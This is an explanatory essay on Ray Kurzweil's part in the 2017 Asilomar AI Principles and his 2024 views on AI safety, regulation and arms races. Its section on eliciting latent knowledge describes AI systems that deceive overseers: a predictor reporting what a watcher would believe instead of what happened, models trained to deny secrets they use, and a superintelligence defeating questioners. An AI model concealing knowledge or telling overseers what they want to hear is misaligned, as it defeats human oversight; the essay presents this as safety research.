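# Ray Kurzweil on the Asilomar AI Principles in The Singularity Is Nearer

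## The 2017 Asilomar conference and Kurzweil's part in it

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short, non-binding guidelines for the research and use of artificial intelligence. Researchers, company leaders and scholars drew them up in January 2017 at a conference in Pacific Grove, California, and more than 5,000 people have signed them since. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil signed them and looked back on them in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

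Kurzweil is best known for predicting that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, will arrive by 2045. He set out the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that by 2045 people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold".

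### The conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded with four others in 2014, convened the conference. Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that he had worried since he was fourteen that the power of technology was growing faster than people's wisdom in managing it. FLI held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 to get researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once. Two open letters from that period, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, drew tens of thousands of supporters, according to FLI's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which presents Asilomar as the next step.

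The conference ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January, according to the programme reproduced in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). One day covered economics, another covered human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything), and the last morning covered law, policy and ethics. Conn lists just under 160 attendees, including Demis Hassabis from DeepMind, Yann LeCun from Facebook, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei from OpenAI. Economists, philosophers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch also attended. Elon Musk attended and helped to pay for the conference.

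The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans. During talks about arms races, he reported, they realised that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

### The meeting of 1975

Asilomar had hosted an earlier conference on the risks of new research, in February 1975. In the early 1970s biochemists had learned to join genes from different species into one molecule, known as recombinant DNA, and some of them feared that a harmless gut bacterium could become a pathogen and escape the laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to halt such experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's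 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists attended the conference.

The participants decided, though not unanimously, to let the research resume under strict conditions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that four levels of containment be matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. The highest required airlocks, negative air pressure and a shower on the way out. Scientists were also to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were to be postponed, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

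The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. The agency paid for most of the research, so it could withdraw money from anyone who ignored them. Legislators proposed various laws in the same years but passed none. The guidelines could be amended, and within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

People who worked on AI risk knew this story well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, announced a 67-page study of the 1975 meeting in *New report* (2015). The study's author, Katja Grace, wanted to find out whether scientists had headed off a danger in advance, and what that might teach people about AI. She attended the 2017 Asilomar conference. Conn's account gives no reason for the choice of site, but the 1975 meeting is the obvious reason.

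The two meetings had less in common than the name implies. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), Berg later attributed the success of the 1975 meeting to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The 2017 agenda ranged from unemployment to the fate of humanity. Blue and Hogan also describe a follow-up meeting held 25 years after the first and attended by many of the original organisers. It concluded that the old model no longer fitted because commercial interests in genetics had grown too strong for scientists to be credible as their own regulators. That objection applies at least as strongly to the 2017 conference, where Google, Facebook and OpenAI helped write the principles. (Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 participants cannot be right, given Conn's list.) In 2017, moreover, no funding agency was waiting to turn the text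 into grant conditions. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* says bluntly that the later conference "only has principles", while the field needs agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them.

### How the participants wrote the principles

The organisers began drafting the principles months before the conference in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.

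At the conference, small groups went through the revised list and produced several new principles, better wording for old ones and, in some cases, rival versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported, which left 23.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who took part, thought the method was the main merit of the result. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he calls FLI's work a "meta-analysis" that consolidated lists published by Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House. Alexander found most of the drafts to be "generic platitudes" and thought it hilarious to watch a room of geniuses debate them over lunch. His own table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reached agreement through discussion. His girlfriend told him that people at other tables "did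 everything short of come to blows".

Because a principle needed 90% approval, about a tenth of the voters could block it. If everyone on Conn's list had voted, that would have been some sixteen people. Wording that people can accept for different reasons is the most likely to survive such a vote, and principle 19 is a good example. It states that there is no consensus and that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Two signatories gave FLI different readings of it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also agreed with it, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He was far more worried about lost jobs.

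A rule like this tends to remove any proposal with an identifiable loser, such as a deadline, an inspector with the right to enter a laboratory, or a stop to some line of research. This is an inference from the principles that survived, because FLI's account does not list the rejected versions. Remarks made on stage offer some support for it. In extracts that appear in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, Hassabis suggests that the most capable developers might agree on safety procedures, or agree to spend perhaps three years verifying their systems. These suggestions are far more specific than any of the principles.

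The 90% also covers only the people FLI had invited. It is good evidence that leading figures in rival companies and in academia could agree to the same wording, but it is little evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, and none of what the public thought.

### What the principles contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups. Principles 1 to 5 concern research: its goal, its funding, links with policymakers, a cooperative culture, and avoiding races in which teams cut corners on safety. Principles 6 to 18, under "Ethics and Values", cover matters such as privacy, shared prosperity, weapons, and value alignment, which means that a highly autonomous system's goals and behaviour should fit human values. Principles 19 to 23 deal with longer-term issues, chiefly the prospect of AI that exceeds human abilities. Seven of the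 principles matter most for Kurzweil's later arguments.

| No. | Title | Core of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Failure Transparency | When an AI system does harm, people should be able to find out why. |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | An autonomous system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation "auditable by a competent human authority". |
| 16 | Human Control | It is for people to decide "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI. |
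| 18 | AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." |
| 20 | Importance | Advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and needs care and resources to match. |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures". |
| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". |

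Principles 7 and 8 address a technical problem that came up repeatedly at the conference. Most modern machine-learning systems cannot explain their choices, and people cannot easily work out the reasons from the millions of numerical weights inside. Alexander gave the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody knows or could find out, even though the system might predict reoffending better than any judge.

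Lin signed the list and then questioned its wording. He said the amount of control principle 16 requires depends on the decision. A driver who swerves by reflex into another car has had an accident, but if a self-driving car does the same thing, it looks premeditated because someone programmed or trained it in advance. He called principle 23 perhaps the most ambitious of all, since it assumes a common set of ethical values that nobody has yet identified.

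None of the 23 principles specifies who should enforce it. Only three use the word "must" (numbers 13, 21 and 22), and many don't specify who should act, such as the one stating that an arms race "should be avoided". The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), written to celebrate the legislature's support, concedes that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that somebody has to interpret the principles, because people disagree about what a healthy society is and how to weigh one person's values against another's. Unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, he argued, the public can only trust "technology elites" to interpret the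 principles fairly. Lin expressed a milder reservation, that norms are much better than nothing but a society that relies on them as its main defence is in for "a rough ride".

Signing the principles required little of people, and many signed. The California Legislature's resolution *CA ACR96* lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others as signatories.

### What Kurzweil did there

33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), from the month after the conference, lists Kurzweil among the signatories of the principles, as does FLI's announcement of August 2018. He wrote in February 2017 that he had taken part in forming the principles, but FLI surveyed every attendee, so his part may have been no greater than anyone else's. He signed the list as a whole. FLI's account of the drafting gives no individual votes, and the conference discouraged participants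 from reporting who said what, so his views on particular principles have to come from his public statements.

Kurzweil gave one of three talks on human-level AI on the Saturday morning, speaking between Hassabis and LeCun. Conn lists Kurzweil's affiliation as Google. That afternoon he sat on a panel of nine, with Tegmark as moderator, that discussed what would follow if researchers succeeded in building human-level AI.

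His main point there was about politics. He said technologists should do all they can to keep AI safe and beneficial, but "I don't think we can solve the problem just technologically." The transcriptions by 33rd Square and the Trustless Computing Association both give that sentence in the same words. In 33rd Square's version, Kurzweil first mentions self-driving cars as an example of how every application brings its own ethical issues. The Trustless Computing Association's version has an ellipsis at that point but continues further. In the continuation, Kurzweil imagines that engineers have built the safest AI possible, but "we've let the political system become totalitarian and evil", in one part of the world or all of it. He concludes that part of the struggle is in politics and social policy. Lin, who was in the audience, remembered it the same way three months later, as a warning that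 even with perfect AI, people would still have to guard against abuse of its power.

The thought experiment shows a gap in principle 10, on value alignment. A system can follow its owner's values exactly and still do great harm if the owner is a tyrant. Principles 17 and 23 are meant to close this gap. Under them, whoever controls advanced AI should respect a society's civic processes and serve all humanity, but these principles are among the hardest to enforce against an unwilling government.

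In a second, weaker remark on the same panel, Kurzweil said, "Human AI is by definition at human levels, therefore is human," and argued that making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical. The inference does not hold as stated, because a machine could equal people at every intellectual task without sharing any of their motives. Much of the discussion in the technical sessions at Asilomar concerned that possibility. Alexander described one proposed remedy, in which a machine watches human behaviour and tries to infer the values behind it. This method would be unnecessary if human-level ability brought human values with it.

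At the Sunday panel on policy and governance, Kurzweil spoke about weapons, presumably from the floor, since he was not one of the seven listed panellists. He gave the example of a drone that carries medicine, which is a dual-use technology because the same aircraft could deliver a weapon. He then asked what goal was reasonable, given that militaries had been pursuing autonomous weapons for 15 to 20 years.

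Kurzweil's question is awkward for principle 18, which treats the arms race as still avoidable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who also signed, agreed that the race had begun, telling FLI that it was happening "already, today". Walsh thought this made the matter urgent because the weapons would be too crude to tell soldiers from civilians. Although Kurzweil signed the principle, his question raises a different difficulty. If the race began around the turn of the century, anyone setting a goal in 2017 would have to specify which weapons or uses to rule out and how to check for them when the civilian version of the machine looks the same.

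## What the 2024 book says about the principles and AI safety

TIME published Kurzweil's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, on 25 June 2024, the day the book came out. In the adaptation, he looks back on the Asilomar principles and sets out what he thinks will keep AI safe.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* discusses AI safety in chapter 7, "Peril", which also covers nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology. In the British edition, the chapter takes up twenty of the nearly three hundred pages of main text. According to the Cato Institute's review (2025), Kurzweil divides the dangers of AI into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment. In misuse, a system does what its operators intend, and they intend harm. In outer misalignment, well-meaning programmers give a system instructions that lead to harm. In inner misalignment, a system learns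 harmful methods for reaching its goal. The TIME essay is mostly about misuse and rivalry between states.

Several reviewers thought the book dealt too lightly with risk. Publishers Weekly's review (2024) complains that the possible harms are "treated largely in passing". Nathaniel Rich's New York Times review (2024) objects that Kurzweil answers gloomy possibilities with "conditional assurances too broad to satisfy any non-optimized brain". Rich cites a sentence from the introduction that promises a much better life on earth if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. He leaves out the next sentence, in which Kurzweil admits the stakes: "Yet if we fail, our very survival is in question." Rich's complaint that the promise depends on too broad a condition still stands, and in the TIME essay Kurzweil tries to explain how that condition could be met for AI.

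### Human control

Kurzweil begins with a US declaration on military AI from early 2023, which urged states to keep nuclear weapons under ultimate human control. He finds that phrase less clear than it seems. If commanders authorise an AI system to "stop an incoming nuclear attack", they have kept control in the sense that they gave the order, but the order doesn't specify how much the system may do to carry it out. A system general enough to stop the attack could also go on the offensive.

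AI is dual-use in general, he continues. His drone from the 2017 panel returns, now carrying medicine to a hospital that rain has cut off and later, perhaps, an explosive to the same hospital. He then asks whether readers would want their own side to observe a ban on lethal autonomous weapons while an enemy ignored it. He takes the likely answer to be the main reason why the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has failed to win over the major military powers. (China endorsed the campaign in 2018 but later clarified that it opposed only the use of such weapons, not their development.)

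Kurzweil's last argument is that people themselves will change. From the 2030s, he expects brain–computer interfaces to add a nonbiological part to human thinking, and he expects that part to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same. He predicts that thought will be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s and asks where human decision-making will be then. He concludes that people should stop relying on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and concentrate on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing.

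Some of these arguments support the conclusion better than others. A drone that bombs a hospital on its owner's orders is fully under human control, so the example shows that control does not guarantee safety, which few people would dispute. The nuclear example is better, because an order can be so broad that the person who gives it decides very little. Only the argument about merging would make the idea of human control meaningless, and it depends on his forecast for the 2030s. It would also make alignment meaningless, because alignment is a relation between an AI system and the people whose wellbeing it should serve, and that requires being able to tell the two apart.

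Kurzweil does not mention principle 16, on human control, although he signed it. The principle permits people to delegate a great deal, so the commanders in his nuclear example comply with it. He argues that their compliance achieves less than it seems to, but a person can consistently sign a principle and think it insufficient. His argument about merging is harder to reconcile with his signature. On his timetable, principle 16 would lose its clear meaning about twenty years after the conference. He had been predicting the merger since at least 2005, so he presumably knew this when he signed. He could have defended the principle as a rule for the transition. Instead he tells readers to put their hopes elsewhere, which treats the principle as less important without quite contradicting it.

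The Cato Institute reviewer notes that Kurzweil expects AI to make nuclear command systems safer by reducing the risk that a faulty sensor sets off a launch. But Kurzweil does not address the danger that an advanced AI might itself start a nuclear exchange. In the TIME essay he comes close to doing so when he asks how much discretion the system should have, but he does not answer the question.

### Explanations that people cannot follow

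Kurzweil says some of the Asilomar principles have been "very influential with AI labs and governments". His examples are principles 7 and 8, which call for transparency when AI causes harm or is involved in court decisions. He finds both "closely reflected" in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order a few months later, though he does not compare the texts.

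He then argues that explanations will help only so much, and uses the board game Go as an example. If a professional asked a program far stronger than any human player why it had placed a stone in an empty corner, the program might truthfully answer that the stone will decide a fight on the other side of the board eighty moves later. To check this, the professional would have to evaluate positions that only the program can evaluate. She could understand the answer and still be unable to see that the move was right. Kurzweil thinks that not even the best human player would "entirely grasp" such a program's reasons without a cybernetic enhancement, and that people will have the same difficulty with most of a superintelligence's decisions.

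That is plausible, but it weakens Principle 8 more than Principle 7. Principle 7 requires only that people be able to find out why a system did harm, and accident investigators often establish a cause without understanding everything about the machine. Principle 8 requires an explanation that a competent human can audit, which a superintelligent judge could seldom provide if Kurzweil is right. In that case, the principle would imply that courts should not use such a judge, so it could still be useful as a limit on where people use AI. Kurzweil does not consider that possibility.

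Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would also find it difficult to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. This is a problem for Kurzweil's preferred aim of aligned systems, because somebody has to specify what they should be aligned with.

Bill Hibbard had criticized principles 7 and 8 on different grounds within weeks of the conference. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* called them "much too narrow" because one applies after an AI has caused harm and the other applies in court, while many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. He worried, for example, that talking machines could become people's constant companions and shift their political opinions without their noticing, so they would not ask for an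 explanation. He refused to sign the list because it did not require developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced system. He answered critics who feared that disclosure would help criminals by saying that respectable companies also hide misconduct in secret software, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal had shown.

The Go example is less of a problem for Hibbard's proposal than for principles 7 and 8. A player who cannot follow the program's moves still knows that it is trying to win, so she has a good idea of what to expect. Outsiders may not know what a commercial or military system is trying to do, but its developer could tell them without making its individual decisions intelligible. The proposal's weakness is inner misalignment. Developers can disclose what they trained a system to do, but it may have learned to pursue something else without their knowing.

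### Eliciting latent knowledge

Kurzweil singles out research on "eliciting latent knowledge" as a promising response to opaque AI. He says this research aims to ensure that an AI answers a question with all the relevant information it has, "instead of just telling us what it thinks we want to hear".

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and its owner has a machine-learning system that is excellent at predicting the footage. She compares security plans and picks the one with the best predicted footage. Under one plan the diamond stays where it is, but under another a thief takes it and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the footage looks just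 as good. To predict that footage reliably, the system must represent the photograph somewhere in its calculations. The system therefore contains the information the owner most needs, and her problem is how to extract it.

The owner could train the system to answer questions by rewarding it whenever it gives the answer she knows to be correct. But the system could earn every reward either by reporting what actually happened or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. These answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and in those cases she has no correct answers to train it with. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the second, unwanted behavior with a language model that always works out what its questioner is most likely to believe, and says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

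This research fits Kurzweil's argument well. The diamond's owner needs a truthful answer to a question she understands, namely whether the diamond is still there. Unlike the Go professional, she does not have to follow the system's calculations. A working method could let people detect some of the outcomes they care about most, even though it would not make a superintelligence comprehensible.

Researchers now have good evidence that models contain knowledge they do not reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) brings together earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that signals inside a model can predict whether a statement is true even when the text it produces is misleading. The paper also proposes that developers expose a model to evaluators of varying quality during training and tell it which kind it faces, in the hope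 that it will later behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching.

Other researchers have tried to extract the hidden knowledge directly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing her sex. The researchers then tested whether various techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. The most effective ones relied on writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often revealed the secret. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the secrets and so could check the auditor's guesses, which the owner of the diamond cannot do.

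*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports the most optimistic of the recent results. The September 2026 paper estimates a model's underlying belief about an event from a large number of its responses, then measures how much of that estimate's predictive power remains when researchers use only the model's answer to one direct question about the event's probability. For the best models, over 90% remained. Weaker models did much worse. This shows that capable models' stated beliefs usually match the rest of their behaviour. However, a model that told the same false story throughout would also look consistent, so the result does not show that capable models would volunteer a fact their questioner could not check.

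ARC's own follow-up work instead tries to identify the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera, so that a predicted image with some other cause raises an alarm. None of this work solves the 2021 problem in general, and some researchers doubt that a general solution exists, judging by the title of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Kurzweil claimed only that the research was promising, which still seems fair.

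### The race and the missing principles

Kurzweil praises principles 18 and 23, on avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons and on developing superintelligence for everyone's benefit, but he doubts that states will follow them. Superintelligence could be decisive in war and enormously profitable, so military powers have strong incentives to race for it. A race would make misuse more dangerous and tempt developers to neglect alignment. He adds that any fundamental AI capability is very hard to restrict, because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad.

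All this is consistent with endorsing the two principles as ideals. But Kurzweil's earlier question about an enemy that ignores a weapons ban raises a problem. If each side reasons as he invites readers to, each builds the weapons in case the other does, and the result is the arms race to be avoided under principle 18. The usual solution is an agreement that each side can check, so that nobody has to disarm on trust. Kurzweil does not discuss verification in the TIME essay, but Hibbard discussed it in 2017. He thought governments could detect advanced AI by its heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity, and should spend whatever the task required, as they do to detect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

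Kurzweil quotes only principles 7, 8, 18 and 23 in the essay. Some omissions may come from shortening the book for a magazine, but a few are striking. Principle 5 directly addresses his worry about developers who neglect safety in a race, and principle 10 sets the goal of value alignment, which he recommends in place of human control.

The absence of principle 22, on self-improving systems, matters most because self-improvement is central to the future Kurzweil predicts. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes him as writing that "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development" will bring stunning rates of progress. In the introduction, he expects self-improving AI in the 2030s to heighten "both the promise and the peril". The strict controls in principle 22 address that peril, but they would probably keep people in the loop for longer and so slow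 the progress he looks forward to. He may have a way to reconcile the controls with that progress, but the essay does not contain one.

### What Kurzweil proposes

His remedies start with governments. He welcomes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritise safe AI, as well as the European Union's AI Act and a United Nations resolution on trustworthy AI. Early regulation will contain mistakes, he writes, and "the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn and adapt." This is sensible advice for mistakes that a country can recover from, but it is less helpful for a danger that could threaten human survival, where there may be no second attempt. The exponential progress he describes also makes it harder for policymakers to keep up. He puts the doubling time of computing power per dollar at about sixteen months, and legislatures rarely write, pass and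 revise a law that fast.

Kurzweil then makes "one hopeful argument", based on the free market. He writes that "each step toward superintelligence is subject to market acceptance". He argues that people will create artificial general intelligence to solve real problems and have strong incentives to make it beneficial. He also expects AI to reflect human values because it is growing out of the existing economy and "in an important sense it will *be* us." In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of the book, he similarly says that AI is "not an alien invasion".

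The market-acceptance argument has some force. Customers abandon products that visibly fail them, so a company whose system keeps ignoring instructions will lose business. But the argument is hard to reconcile with what Kurzweil says a few paragraphs earlier. Armies are also customers, and he has just explained why they will want superintelligence for war. He has also argued that people will not understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, and buyers cannot reject a flaw they cannot see. Customers may even prefer AI systems that tell them what they want to hear.

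Social media is an awkward precedent here. Becca Rothfeld's Washington Post review (2024) accuses Kurzweil of fretting about bioterrorists and runaway nanobots while ignoring ordinary harms, such as misinformation, online radicalisation and eating disorders among teenage girls. Billions of people accepted the products she blames. Market acceptance shows that users wanted a product at the time, but it is weak evidence of how the product later affected them or people who never chose it.

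Kurzweil rests his case on human institutions rather than the market. "Ultimately, the most important approach", he writes, is to protect and improve human governance and social institutions, and he hopes that advancing ethical ideals will continue to reduce violence. His earlier TIME essay, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, ended in much the same way. Of all his remedies, better governance follows most naturally from his premises, because if the same drone can carry medicine or a bomb, much depends on who gives the orders and who can stop them. The decline in violence is weaker support, because everyday violence can fall while the worst possible war becomes more destructive.

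He also says little about how to improve institutions or what to do about bad ones. The New Republic's reviewer finds in the book "a general lack of suspicion" about the motives of states and corporations. One example is his response to a Meta project to translate brain activity into language, whose prototype predicted with 97% accuracy the words users were thinking. Kurzweil was only disappointed that the company had stopped it. The Cato Institute's reviewer shares his general preference for letting innovation proceed without prior permission, but worries that he overlooks governments that will use AI to monitor and censor their citizens. Kurzweil raised this danger in 2017, when he asked the Asilomar audience to imagine safe AI in the hands of a totalitarian state. Including it in the essay would have given the remarks on governance a clearer purpose.

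Kurzweil finds reassurance in the history of nuclear weapons. When he was growing up, he recalls, most people around him thought nuclear war almost inevitable, yet humanity "found the wisdom to refrain from using these terrible weapons". The decades without nuclear war since 1945 show that a dangerous technology need not lead to catastrophe, but not that states avoid arms races. States refrained from using these weapons but still built them in vast numbers. The Cato Institute's review puts the number of active warheads at 64,449 in 1986 and about 9,440 today. Nuclear weapons are also easier to keep from spreading than AI, since they require scarce materials and have few civilian buyers. By Kurzweil's own account, AI is useful for almost everything and very hard to restrict.

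### Spreading AI widely

Kurzweil ends by calling for AI's powers to be "broadly distributed", in the hope that what AI does will then reflect the values of all people. He reasons that AI will enhance people's intelligence whatever their values, and so can serve "both promise and peril". That premise could as easily support the opposite conclusion, because if AI strengthens people whatever their values, distributing it widely also strengthens malicious people.

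His proposal makes good sense as protection against tyranny. A government or company with sole control of superintelligence could impose its values on everyone, which principle 23 is meant to prevent. But the proposal offers much less protection against small groups that want to do great damage. Most people's good values would not protect humanity if one person in ten million could start a pandemic. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control. If so, distributing superintelligence widely would increase the main risk.

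Kurzweil replies that AI will also "radically enhance our ability to deal with those threats". The Cato Institute's review describes the defences he has in mind. Scientists would sequence a new virus's genetic material in about a day and then quickly design countermeasures with the help of AI. He also proposes a nanotechnological "immune system" of protective nanobots to counter destructive, self-replicating ones. The protective nanobots might work, but the reviewer points out that they would have to be in place worldwide before the destructive ones began to multiply. That would require a good deal of central coordination.

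The conflict is smaller if distribution means sharing AI's benefits and giving people a say in its use, while developers keep its most dangerous abilities behind safeguards. Kurzweil does not say whether he means this or open access to the technology. Sharing the benefits this way would also require a political plan. Rothfeld asks why AI's benefits should reach everyone when the world's ample food supply does not, and the answer she finds in the book is that "we'll need smart government policies".

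## How the 2024 position compares with Kurzweil's earlier statements

Several of Kurzweil's arguments in the TIME essay, which came from the 2024 book, had already appeared in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), sometimes in almost the same words, but the older chapter is gloomier. In 2005 he wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", although he expected a good outcome for other reasons. The gloomier tone may surprise readers who know his reputation for optimism. Sarosiek, in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, calls the 2024 book "overly idealistic". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risks from AI, describes him as "much more optimistic" than the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge about people's ability to control human-level AI.

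### Relinquishment and defence in 2005

Chapter 8 covers the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics Kurzweil mainly means "strong AI", his term for AI at or above the human level. He was responding to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in a Wired cover story about technologies that copy themselves, and to the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought people already had enough technology. McKibben advocated relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a dangerous technology.

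Kurzweil had earlier rejected bans on whole fields of technology because patients would lose treatments and a country that stopped would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because many separate projects were leading to it through miniaturisation. He did accept narrow bans, which he called "fine-grained relinquishment". His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, though he wanted exceptions for defensive nanobots and space probes. He also wrote that society may sometimes need "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums", like the one in genetics before the 1975 Asilomar conference.

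Kurzweil also argued that broad bans would make the world less safe. In the questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he said they would drive development underground and keep responsible scientists from the tools they need for defence. In the book, he cited computer viruses as evidence, arguing that defenders had kept them to a nuisance in an almost unregulated industry because the necessary knowledge was widely available. He expected people to respond even more seriously to threats that could kill.

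They probably would, but the comparison with computer viruses still understates the danger. Engineers can usually repair the damage and update the software after a computer virus gets past the defences, whereas an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people before anyone had a treatment.

Kurzweil knew that the defences he wanted did not yet exist, and his most urgent recommendation was to fund them. He had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, which he put at less than 1% of GDP. Most of the money would go to antiviral drugs at first. He also wanted random blood tests around the world to detect new pathogens, and faster approval of medical technology, which the US Food and Drug Administration was delaying by five to ten years. He wrote that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths.

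### Strong AI in 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil did not think these measures would stop a hostile AI. One safeguard he favored for nanotechnology was the "broadcast architecture", in which nanobots must get their copying instructions from a secure central server, whose operators can refuse to send them. This works only because nanobots are not intelligent, and an intelligent machine would find a way around the restriction. He also mentioned proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, for "friendly AI" that would keep supporting human values as it redesigned itself. He found them useful for discussion but thought it "infeasible today" to guarantee that future AI would embody human ethics.

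That left him with the market and with society's values. Four of his statements from 2005 have close counterparts in the 2024 essay.

| Subject | 2005 book | 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Market acceptance | "each step is subject to market acceptance" | "each step toward superintelligence is subject to market acceptance" |
| AI's values (p. 420 in 2005) | "it will reflect our values because it will be us" | AI will reflect our values "because in an important sense it will *be* us" |
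| Technical safeguards (p. 424 in 2005) | "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area" | "focus on how to make the AI systems safe and aligned" |
| Regulation | "no measurable effect" on the trends in the book | "Any early regulation will inevitably make mistakes", but policymakers can learn |

Kurzweil kept the market argument but gave it less weight. In 2005 he said that an open free market would provide "the most constructive environment" for technology to embody widespread human values, and he warned that secretive government programmes would make dangerous uses more likely to dominate. In 2024 he presents market acceptance as only "one hopeful argument" and drops the warning about government.

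His reason for saying that AI "will be us" also shifted. In 2005 he relied mostly on his prediction that AI would be inside people's bodies and brains. In the corresponding sentence from 2024, he relies on AI's origins in a "deeply integrated economic infrastructure", although he predicts that merger with AI elsewhere in the essay. The newer reason is weaker because a product can come out of the existing economy and still reflect its buyers' values only in a very limited sense, as cigarettes do.

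Kurzweil partly changed his view on technical safeguards. In 2005 he argued that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence devises. In 2024 he recommends alignment and calls research on eliciting latent knowledge promising. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because he had ruled out only a "purely" technical strategy and he still ranks governance above alignment research. He had also wanted more money for defences against dangerous AI as strong AI came closer. But he used to think nobody could yet guarantee an AI's values, and he now tells readers to aim for aligned AI. He does not explain how this fits with his earlier argument, which would apply to some of the new research. An AI that was much cleverer than its questioners and wanted to deceive them might well defeat their attempts to elicit what it knows.

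The contrast on regulation is smaller than it looks from the quotations. "No measurable effect" comes from chapter 9, where Kurzweil answers critics who expected governments to halt the trends he had described, and he calls regulation "a vital issue" in the same sentence. He argued that information technology had kept improving under extensive regulation, and that limits on stem-cell research had only pushed scientists towards other methods. This claim is about the pace of technology and is compatible with thinking that rules make products safer. He had already written in chapter 8 that safety regulations "will remain appropriate".

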